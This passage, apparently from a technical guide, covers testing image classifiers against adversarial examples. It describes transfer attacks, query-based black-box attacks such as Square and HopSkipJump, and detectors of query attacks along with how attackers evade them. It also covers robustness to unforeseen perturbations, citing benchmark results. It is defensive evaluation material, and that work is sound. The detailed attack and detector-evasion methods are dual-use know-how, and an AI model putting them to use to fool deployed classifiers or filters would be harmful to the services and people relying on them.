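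Models that supplied examples for ensemble adversarial training can't serve as substitutes in the test, because the target has already learned to resist their examples. With any other substitute, the tester should first confirm that the attack works on the substitute itself. In Papernot and colleagues' table it worked more than 93% of the time, so a broken attack can't explain the 1.31%. Running several methods, such as plain PGD, the momentum attack and random resizing, guards against any one of them fitting its substitute too closely.

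The perturbation limit should be the one in the threat model, even where published transfer results use 16/255. Random noise of the same size is an easy control to run, since any errors it causes do not depend on shared gradients. Reporting separate results for images that the target classifies correctly without an attack keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful transfers.

The tester then combines the results with the white-box ones image by image, as in the earlier example of 100 images. If a transferred example succeeds where the white-box attack failed, the tester can restart that attack from it. If these restarts find many more errors, the white-box search was getting stuck and its score needs correcting.

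## Testing with queries to the model itself

A transfer attack's success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. A query attack works on the target directly, using either the scores the target returns or only its predicted label.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one number in the image at a time. In the two-sided version, the attacker raises the number by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

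gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change of size 1 to number i alone. The estimate takes two queries per number. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a ten-step PGD attack would need about 3 million.

Practical attacks instead change the whole image at once, in random directions uₖ, and average the results:

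g ≈ average over k of ( L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ) ) / 2σ · uₖ

Estimating the gradient from 50 random directions takes 100 queries. If the loss is close to linear, the estimate has an expected cosine similarity with the true gradient of about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. The estimate is only a rough guide to the gradient, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker can take 61 such steps with the queries needed to estimate one full gradient pixel by pixel, and can correct course after each step. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) describes an estimator of this type that needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel differences.

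An attack doesn't need an accurate gradient to succeed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results indicating that an attack that gets the signs right for only the top 20–30% of gradient entries can succeed more than 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

These estimates are limited as a test because they measure the slope of the loss near the image. If training has made that slope misleading, an accurate estimate misdirects the attack just as the true gradient would. Larger displacements σ help somewhat because they sample the loss further from the image.

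### Random search with squares

Square, the query attack in AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, set the alteration inside it to either +ε or −ε.
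3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct label's lead over the next label, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

In the ImageNet tests, the first squares were 50 pixels wide and covered 5% of the picture. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the width shrank to 3 pixels by the end. Each colour value stays at the edge of its allowed range, unless that would make it darker than black or brighter than white, because successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie there.

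The square shape matters because convolutional networks process an image in small patches. A 6 by 6 square contains sixteen complete 3 by 3 patches, while a 3 by 12 strip of the same area contains ten. On an undefended ResNet-50, the Square attack needed an average of 73 queries at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255). The average rose to 339 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels over the image. On an undefended VGG-16, the median was one query, so the attack's initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

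A random search can also get stuck, so restarts are useful. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search on each image many times with different random seeds, and found different successful alterations, some much better than others.

### Following the decision boundary with labels

When the model returns only labels, small changes to a correctly classified image usually reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. A binary search along the line between the two images finds a point close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

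The attacks differ in how they move from there:

- Boundary Attack takes small random steps along the boundary and towards the original, keeping those that leave the image misclassified.
- HopSkipJump estimates which direction is perpendicular to the boundary, takes a step that way into the misclassified region, and then returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original.
- GeoDA also estimates the perpendicular, but treats the boundary as nearly flat and searches from the original image straight along that direction.

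HopSkipJump makes its estimate by sending the model many slightly displaced copies of the boundary image. It adds the displacements that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one. Suppose an image has only two numbers, and the displacements (1, 0) and (0, −1) give a wrong label while (0, 1) and (−1, 0) give the correct one. The sum is (1, 0) + (0, −1) − (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (2, −2), which points directly into the misclassified region.

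If the boundary is flat, 100 labels taken at the boundary on CIFAR-10 give a direction with an expected cosine of 0.14 to the true perpendicular, about as good as 100 score queries in the paired scheme above. Label-only attacks need more queries largely because they have to find the boundary and return to it after every step. A curved boundary also makes the estimate worse.

For ℓ∞ limits, RayS searches only among changes that move every number in the image by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every change up, then flips the signs in halves of the image, then quarters and so on, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. Liu and colleagues prove that with enough queries this kind of search can approach the direction FGSM would take. Their attack starts from a pattern based on the frequencies in the clean image, which it can compute without queries, and flips connected parts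 of that pattern together. They designed it for cases where few queries are allowed, including fewer than 100.

### The usual result on adversarially trained models

Query attacks normally find fewer errors than white-box attacks. *RobustBlack* compared them on adversarially trained ImageNet models with a limit of 4/255. Square and SignFlip, a label-only attack that flips random signs in the alteration, each had 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

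| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | Square, scores | SignFlip, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

Models that did better under AutoAttack also did better against Square and, with one tiny exception, against SignFlip, so the white-box score predicted the black-box ranking well here. It predicted small differences poorly, since moving from ConvNeXt-B to the larger ConvNeXt-L lowered AutoAttack's success rate by about 2 points but Square's by only 0.3.

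Adding queries to a transfer attack helped only a little against the robust model. TREMBA uses substitute models to learn a compressed set of promising alterations, then searches that set by querying the target. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images and the robust one on 3.6%. Raising the query limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 increased its success rate on the robust model to 5.2%.

The gap between Square and AutoAttack depends partly on the query budget. On MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the 88.13% under the best white-box attack known at the time. A network trained with TRADES kept 92.58%, less than the 93.33% under the best known white-box attack. A score-based attacker with enough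 queries could therefore find most of the errors. The success rates in *RobustBlack* apply to attackers limited to 1,000 queries and could rise with a larger budget.

### When a query attack does more damage

With masked gradients, the order reverses. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network under an ℓ∞ limit. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under ℓ2 limits instead, PGD did badly even with many restarts. The query attacks had 10,000 queries per image, and these are the network's accuracies:

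| ℓ2 limit | PGD, one start | PGD, 100 restarts | SimBA, scores | SignHunter, scores | Square, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 58.1% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

All five attacks had the same ℓ2 limit in each row, so the new perturbation set can't explain why Square found so many errors that PGD missed. At a limit of 2.0, the white-box test with 100 restarts overestimated accuracy by at least 43 points.

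SimBA and SignHunter, the other query attacks, did less damage than PGD, as expected, so someone who had run only one of them might have concluded that the gradients were fine. SignHunter did the least damage because it tries only alterations that change every number by the same amount, which suits an ℓ∞ limit but excludes most of the alterations that an ℓ2 limit allows. A failed query attack is reassuring only if the attack suits the limit and has worked on similar models.

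Masking can also make white-box testing require much more computation. Logit Squeezing is a defence that keeps a network's output scores small. On MNIST, a network trained with it kept 70.6% accuracy under a single run of PGD and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. One run of Square with a limit of 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

### Robustness gain under white-box and label-only attacks

Adversarial training can also help less against label-only attackers than a white-box test suggests, even when nothing is wrong with the gradients. Rahmati and colleagues measured this on two ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They define the robustness gain as

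η = (ℓ2 length needed to fool the robust network) / (ℓ2 length needed to fool the ordinary network)

The white-box figure comes from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats. Across 1,000 images, the average length of the alteration was 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the robust one, about 17 times as long.

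They then ran Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA on 300 images that both networks classified correctly. The gain was smaller for these label-only attacks than for DeepFool, and it grew as the attacker was allowed more queries.

Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images, which helps the defender, but it also makes the boundary flatter. The perpendicular to a flat boundary is the same everywhere, so an attacker can estimate it at one point and use it at another. DeepFool also needs fewer steps on the robust network, because a linear model describes that network better. It took a median of two steps and a maximum of four, compared with a median of four and a maximum of fifteen on the ordinary network.

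The comparison between GeoDA and HopSkipJump best supports this explanation. For a given number of queries, the two attacks needed alterations of almost the same length on the ordinary network, but GeoDA needed much shorter ones than HopSkipJump on the robust network. GeoDA is the attack that relies most on a flat boundary, so one would expect this difference if flatness helps the attacker.

The low gain at small query counts is weaker evidence, because the gain is a ratio and would be low there even if both boundaries were equally curved. An attack with few queries stops far from the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the shortest successful alterations have lengths of 0.2 and 3.6, a ratio of 18. If stopping early adds 10 to both lengths, the ratio falls to 13.6/10.2, or about 1.3. If more queries reduce the excess to 1, the ratio rises to about 3.8.

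Excesses of this size are realistic. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) ran HopSkipJump and GeoDA on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with about 500 queries, and both attacks altered the images by an average ℓ2 length of about 49. That is more than 200 times the length DeepFool needed on Rahmati and colleagues' ordinary network, though the images and the trained networks differed.

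The study also covers only one adversarially trained network and, for the label-only attacks, only 300 images. The robust network needed larger alterations than the ordinary one under every attack and at every query count, so a smaller gain doesn't mean that adversarial training made the network easier to attack. A developer should therefore expect some protection against label-only attackers, but shouldn't quote the white-box factor of 17 as the amount of that protection.

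### Limiting and detecting queries

Limiting queries per account makes query-based attacks harder, but an attacker can divide the queries among several accounts.

Some detectors look for groups of suspiciously similar queries. Blacklight cuts each image into segments, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each, and compares a random selection of these hashes with a database of past queries from all accounts. If too many match, it flags the query. PIHA works similarly but uses perceptual hashes, which are meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly.

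Attackers have adapted to both ideas. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes OARS, an attack that adds random changes to its queries so that they look less alike. A defender can respond by flagging weaker similarities, but this also catches innocent customers, such as someone submitting successive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack that keeps images close to each other while changing their fingerprints. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

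Lee and colleagues propose a detector with two stages. The first uses secret randomness in its fingerprints, so that an attacker can't work out which changes will avoid a match. The second examines how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the sequence of scores that ordinary similar images shouldn't have. In their tests on Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square, the detection rate reached 100% with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an existing detector. They also report that their detector is robust against OARS.

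Even a 6% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. If one query sequence in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every attack. Banning accounts automatically would then mostly punish innocent customers. The detector could still be useful for choosing which accounts to investigate.

### Changing the scores that attackers see

A defence can also return misleading scores. AAA, a defence from 2022, leaves the label unchanged but alters the reported lead of the correct label's score over the next highest. Its simplest version divides the possible leads into intervals, and within each interval the reported lead rises as the true lead falls. With intervals of length 6, an attacker who cuts the true lead from 5 to 4 sees the reported lead rise from 1 to 2, and so undoes a change that was working.

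Attackers can counter this by searching in the opposite direction. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, adapted the Square attack to do this whenever it stops making progress. They also tried versions that sometimes accept an apparently worse alteration. Their own defence, DLD, breaks the curve into many short pieces that slope alternately up and down, so neither direction is reliable for long.

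The table shows their results for an ordinary WideResNet-50 on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with a limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. RND is a defence that adds random noise to the image before classification.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Under standard Square | Under the most damaging of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| RND, larger noise setting | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
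| AAA, simplest version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave-shaped version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA's simplest version did best in the standard test but was the weakest of the four defences once the attacker adapted. DLD held up better, but the adaptive test used four versions of a single attack that Fu and colleagues chose themselves. None of these versions repeats a query to average out random noise, a natural tactic against RND. Fu and colleagues also prove that DLD makes an attack very unlikely to succeed even with unlimited queries, but the proof covers only an attacker who follows the standard procedure and whose steps change the scores very little.

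Neither AAA nor DLD makes the model itself more robust. Both leave the predicted label of every image unchanged, so every adversarial example still fools the model and worst-case accuracy stays the same. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD has no effect on label-only attacks. An attacker can switch to a label-only attack, or make adversarial examples on a substitute model and send the target only the finished images.

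Query limits and detectors that block accounts also make adversarial examples harder to find without removing any. They can still be worthwhile, particularly when the model has had adversarial training and the attacker needs more queries to begin with. RND is different because its noise can change the label, which may remove some adversarial examples and create others. It also reduces accuracy on clean images.

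To measure the model's robustness, a tester should therefore switch these measures off and give the query attacks as many queries and restarts as the computing budget allows. Square is a good first choice when scores are available, followed by GeoDA or HopSkipJump for ℓ2 limits and a sign-flipping search for ℓ∞ limits. The tester can then estimate how many queries an attack would take in practice by running a second test on the complete service, with the measures on and an attacker who knows about them.

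## Testing with perturbations the model was not trained on

The white-box, transfer and query attacks in the earlier tests mostly stayed within the perturbation set used in training. Real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can rotate it, tint it or lay a pattern over it without access to the model's weights. These changes can succeed even if the model's white-box score at 8/255 is accurate.

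### How little the usual limits overlap

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 0.031, lets the attacker pick any point in a 3,072-dimensional cube around the image. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the cube has a radius of 0.031, the distance from the image to each face. The corners, where every number has changed by the full amount, are at an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, which is 55 times as far as the faces. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the corners are 388 times as far.

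The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows some changes that stay within the ℓ∞ limit and others that exceed it. If the attacker spreads a change of ℓ2 size 0.5 evenly over the whole image, each number changes by 0.009, well within the ℓ∞ limit. If the attacker puts it all into one pixel, spread evenly over the three colour values, each value changes by 0.29, more than nine times the limit. A change of this size exceeds the ℓ∞ limit if it is spread evenly over fewer than about 250 of the image's 3,072 numbers.

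A linear classifier shows why a model can be strong against one kind of change and weak against another. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as before. Under an ℓ2 limit the reduction is ε‖w‖₂, because the best alteration points along the weights. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of all the changes, the attacker spends everything on the number with the largest weight, and the reduction is ε times that weight. The table gives the reduction per unit of ε for two sets of weights with the same ℓ2 length:

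| Weights | ℓ∞ attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ1 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes favours a few large weights, while training against ℓ1 changes favours many small ones.

### Carry-over between norms

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter measured how well robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to others. They used CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 limit lets an attacker change 12 colour values in an image from darkest to brightest. The last column counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

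| PGD training on | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Robustness carried over well from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 at these limits, less well from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, and poorly from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. The network in the last row shows gradient masking. It resisted the ℓ1 version of PGD reasonably well, but attacks that use only its predicted labels broke it.

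On MNIST the carry-over was worse. A network with 90.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks kept 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain this failure by looking at the network's first layer. ℓ∞ training with a limit of 0.3 had taught it to apply a threshold, roughly

z = max(0, α(x − 0.3))

where x is a pixel value and α a positive constant. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise them only to 0.3, so z stays at zero and the alteration has no effect. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can raise a few pixels to 0.5 or more, which gets past the threshold. But z is flat below 0.3, so the gradient at a black pixel is zero and PGD doesn't learn that a larger change would work. An attack that simply tries large changes can find out. This is why, in the previous section,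 the Square attack did so much more damage than PGD to the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under ℓ2 limits.

The same threshold probably explains why that network's accuracy dropped sharply at ℓ∞ limits just above 0.3. A network can't rely on such a threshold for CIFAR-10 images, because they are not mostly black, but adversarial training still gives less protection beyond the training limit, as Gomes's tests at 16/255 showed.

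### Training with a larger limit

Training with a larger ℓ∞ limit is an obvious response, but it can reduce robustness to other changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks that were absent from training: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, fog, snow and a striped noise called Gabor noise. For each attack they used six sizes and computed

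score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as networks that trained on the attack itself. An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. These are the scores after ℓ∞ training:

| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
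| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

From 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the mean score for the other attacks fell by almost 5. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen a network that was less robust, on average, to the others.

ℓ2 training did better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the compute and reached 50.9.

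Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that training on strong elastic warping raised accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against all four other types of attack.

### Rotations, snow and overlays

Small rotations are one of the simplest tests, because the attacker can try them all and check whether any causes a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. An ordinary network classified 5.9% of images correctly under the worst combination. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only about 9% under rotations and shifts. A network trained on rotations and shifts had about 83% accuracy under them and 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks.

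An expanded version of the unforeseen-adversaries paper (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) tests a wider range of image changes on the full ImageNet dataset. The researchers wrote 19 attacks and used eight of them as the test. The attacks use gradients to choose details such as the brightness of each added snowflake. Among the eight, "Glitch" turns the image grey and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bands, and "Kaleidoscope" overlays coloured polygons. The table shows accuracy under a standard ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, mean accuracy over the eight new attacks, and accuracy under five of them individually.

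| Model | ℓ∞ | Mean of eight | JPEG | Elastic | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 21.4% | 16.1% | 4.0% |

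Adversarial training helped against most of the new attacks, but much less than against the attack it was trained on. It did almost nothing against the polygons. The large network in the last row had no adversarial training and no ℓ∞ robustness, but it had a higher mean score than both robust ResNets. It was much bigger and had far more pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary training is better.

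Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training based on the means, but in this table the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the two networks average 10.2% and 10.4%. ℓ2 training may still be the better default, since the smaller studies found an advantage on several attacks, but its size depends heavily on which attacks a benchmark includes.

A visible patch is even further from the perturbations usually used in training. A 5 by 5 pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 numbers by up to their full range, which gives the perturbation an ℓ2 size of up to 8.7. The polygon results suggest that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training would help little against patches, but a developer worried about stickers on road signs needs to test with actual patches.

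Natural corruptions, such as blur and bad weather, are a different test from attacks because nobody chooses them to cause errors. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks with random settings, models' accuracy tracked their accuracy on ImageNet-C, a standard set of random corruptions. With optimised settings, the pattern across models more closely resembled the one for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Training on random image distortions raised a ResNet-50's mean accuracy under the optimised attacks only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Good accuracy on random corruptions is therefore weak evidence of robustness to corruptions that an attacker has optimised.

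Even within one kind of perturbation, robustness to some variants may not carry over to others. In their 2025 study of training data, Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images, half of them overlaid with a semi-transparent geometric pattern. The networks became robust to patterns with a different structure, but not to patterns with different colours. Six human participants, choosing among ten classes, averaged over 93% accuracy at every level of opacity tested.

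### Average and worst-case scores

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 robust CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. For each of the 180 attacks, they calculated a score by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack, and multiplying by 100. The best model's average score was 67.8. On its own worst attack, each model scored 3.3 or less and did no better than random guessing. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest. On one of these, elastic warping, the best average score was 38.5.

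Some methods that improve ℓ∞ robustness helped less against perturbations the networks were not trained on. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the networks became less robust to elastic warping. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones, which may have overfitted to the type of attack used in training.

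Most of these models date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem persists. In 2026, Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models with several norms and reported a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

### A task where two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some tasks, no classifier can be robust to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. Their proof uses the kind of task that Tsipras and colleagues used to argue that robustness reduces accuracy. The earlier example had one strong feature of ±1, which is right 95% of the time, and a hundred weak features averaging ±0.3. The ℓ∞ attacker can again change every feature by 0.6, and the ℓ1 attacker can make changes that add up to 2.

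| Features used | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong one | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The hundred weak ones | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The ℓ1 attacker has just enough to reverse the strong feature, but spending the same amount on the weak ones hardly moves their total.

Combining the features doesn't make a classifier robust to both attacks either. If the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of the +1 inputs by 0.6, the weak features then average −0.3, while the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of the −1 inputs, the weak features still average −0.3, and the strong feature is now +1 in 95% of cases. The two groups of altered inputs are statistically identical, so whichever label the classifier gives one of them, it is wrong for one of the two classes. The same argument works with the classes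 swapped, so the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

They prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. The rotation attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak features. A classifier can withstand the rotations by ignoring those positions, but it then relies on features that the ℓ∞ attacker can overwrite. The lower bound on the average error approaches 50% as N grows.

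These proofs show that better training can't always remove a conflict between perturbation types. However, they concern a made-up task with particular limits, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such tasks need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the conflict affects robustness on real images.

### Training on several types at once

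Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several perturbation types. The "max" strategy runs one attack per type on each image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. The "average" strategy trains on all the results. Both multiply the computation needed for the attack steps by the number of types.

On CIFAR-10, separate networks, each trained on one type of attack, reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. If resisting one type did not make it harder to resist the other, a single network could have withstood both on 66.2% of images. The best network trained on both reached 61.1%. When ℓ∞ attacks were paired with rotations and shifts, the best result was 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%. The jointly trained networks also classified every attacked training image correctly, so they may have memorised images because they lacked features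 that resist both types of attack.

On MNIST, joint training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks did much worse. The network again learned thresholds, which hid the gradient from the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks during training. Attacks that use only the network's predicted labels reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

Maini and colleagues changed the attack instead. At each iteration, their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes the gradient once, tries the best ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps from the current point, and keeps whichever raises the loss most. A single attack can therefore switch between perturbation types from one iteration to the next. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with the same limits as before.

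| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, MSD raised accuracy under all attacks from 15.6% to 47.0%. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 2.2 points on clean images. On MNIST, accuracy under all attacks rose more, from 3.7% to 58.4%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 90.3% to 62.7%. MSD was also easier to tune than the max strategy. On MNIST, about 40% of MSD's trial settings gave more than 50% accuracy under a mix of attacks, while only 10% of the max strategy's settings gave more than 40%.

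A recent alternative, *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), trains a separate copy of the network for each task, such as ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and clean images. It combines the copies' weights in a running average, much like the weight averaging described earlier. After an initial period, every copy regularly restarts from this average, which keeps the copies close enough for averaging to work. Wang, Mo and colleagues report a better balance between ℓ∞ robustness, ℓ2 robustness and clean accuracy than earlier methods. The finished model is no larger than an ordinary one, but training has to update two or three networks and run a separate attack for each norm. The main version trains against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, between which robustness already carries over fairly well, but not against ℓ1 attacks or rotations.

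Training on several types of perturbation doesn't cover combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who divide their budget between two types, such as a smaller rotation followed by a smaller ℓ∞ change. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained on both types from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered it by only 3 points on CIFAR-10. They prove that mixing two norms this way gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

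### Training on what people can't see

Instead of listing types of change, a developer can train on every change that people wouldn't notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated this set with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal values. If φ(x) is the list of these values for image x, after rescaling each layer, the distance between two images is

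d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

In an online study, this distance correlated well with how noticeable participants found seven types of alteration. During training, the attack maximises the loss, with a penalty whenever the distance exceeds the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a perceptually trained network on 100 ImageNet classes, using five types of attack that were absent from its training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. The network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

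Other benchmarks show smaller gains. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 26.2% under their own attacks on 100 classes, compared with 22.6% for the best ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) introduced variation regularisation, which penalises how much the network's high-level features vary under attack. Adding it raised the mean to 29.5%. In MultiRobustBench, the same combination had the best worst-case score, the 3.3 mentioned above, but its clean accuracy was only 72.5%, compared with 88.9% for the model with the best average score.

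The perceptual set also excludes changes that people notice but that don't alter the right answer, such as a sticker or the coloured polygons.

Additions that take less compute can also help. Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, a method that blends other pictures into the training images. Mean accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under attack, so it works better as a supplement to adversarial training than as a replacement.

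### Adapting as new attacks appear

A developer can also accept that some attacks will be new and update the model when they appear. Talluri credits this idea, called continual adaptive robustness, to *Position* (2024), which argues for resilience to adversarial examples. Talluri also describes a training method, published by Dai and colleagues in 2025, in which the developer fine-tunes the existing model on each new type of attack instead of retraining from scratch. A penalty on the model's output scores helps it stay robust to older types.

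According to Talluri, the method better preserved robustness to earlier attacks in tests with more than 100 combinations of attacks. All the attacks came from a fixed list, and the method offers no guarantee against types of attack that training hasn't covered. The model also remains exposed to a new attack from its first use until the developer notices it and finishes updating the model. Continual training therefore suits a hosted service better than a model inside a device that rarely gets updates.

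### Choosing the test perturbations

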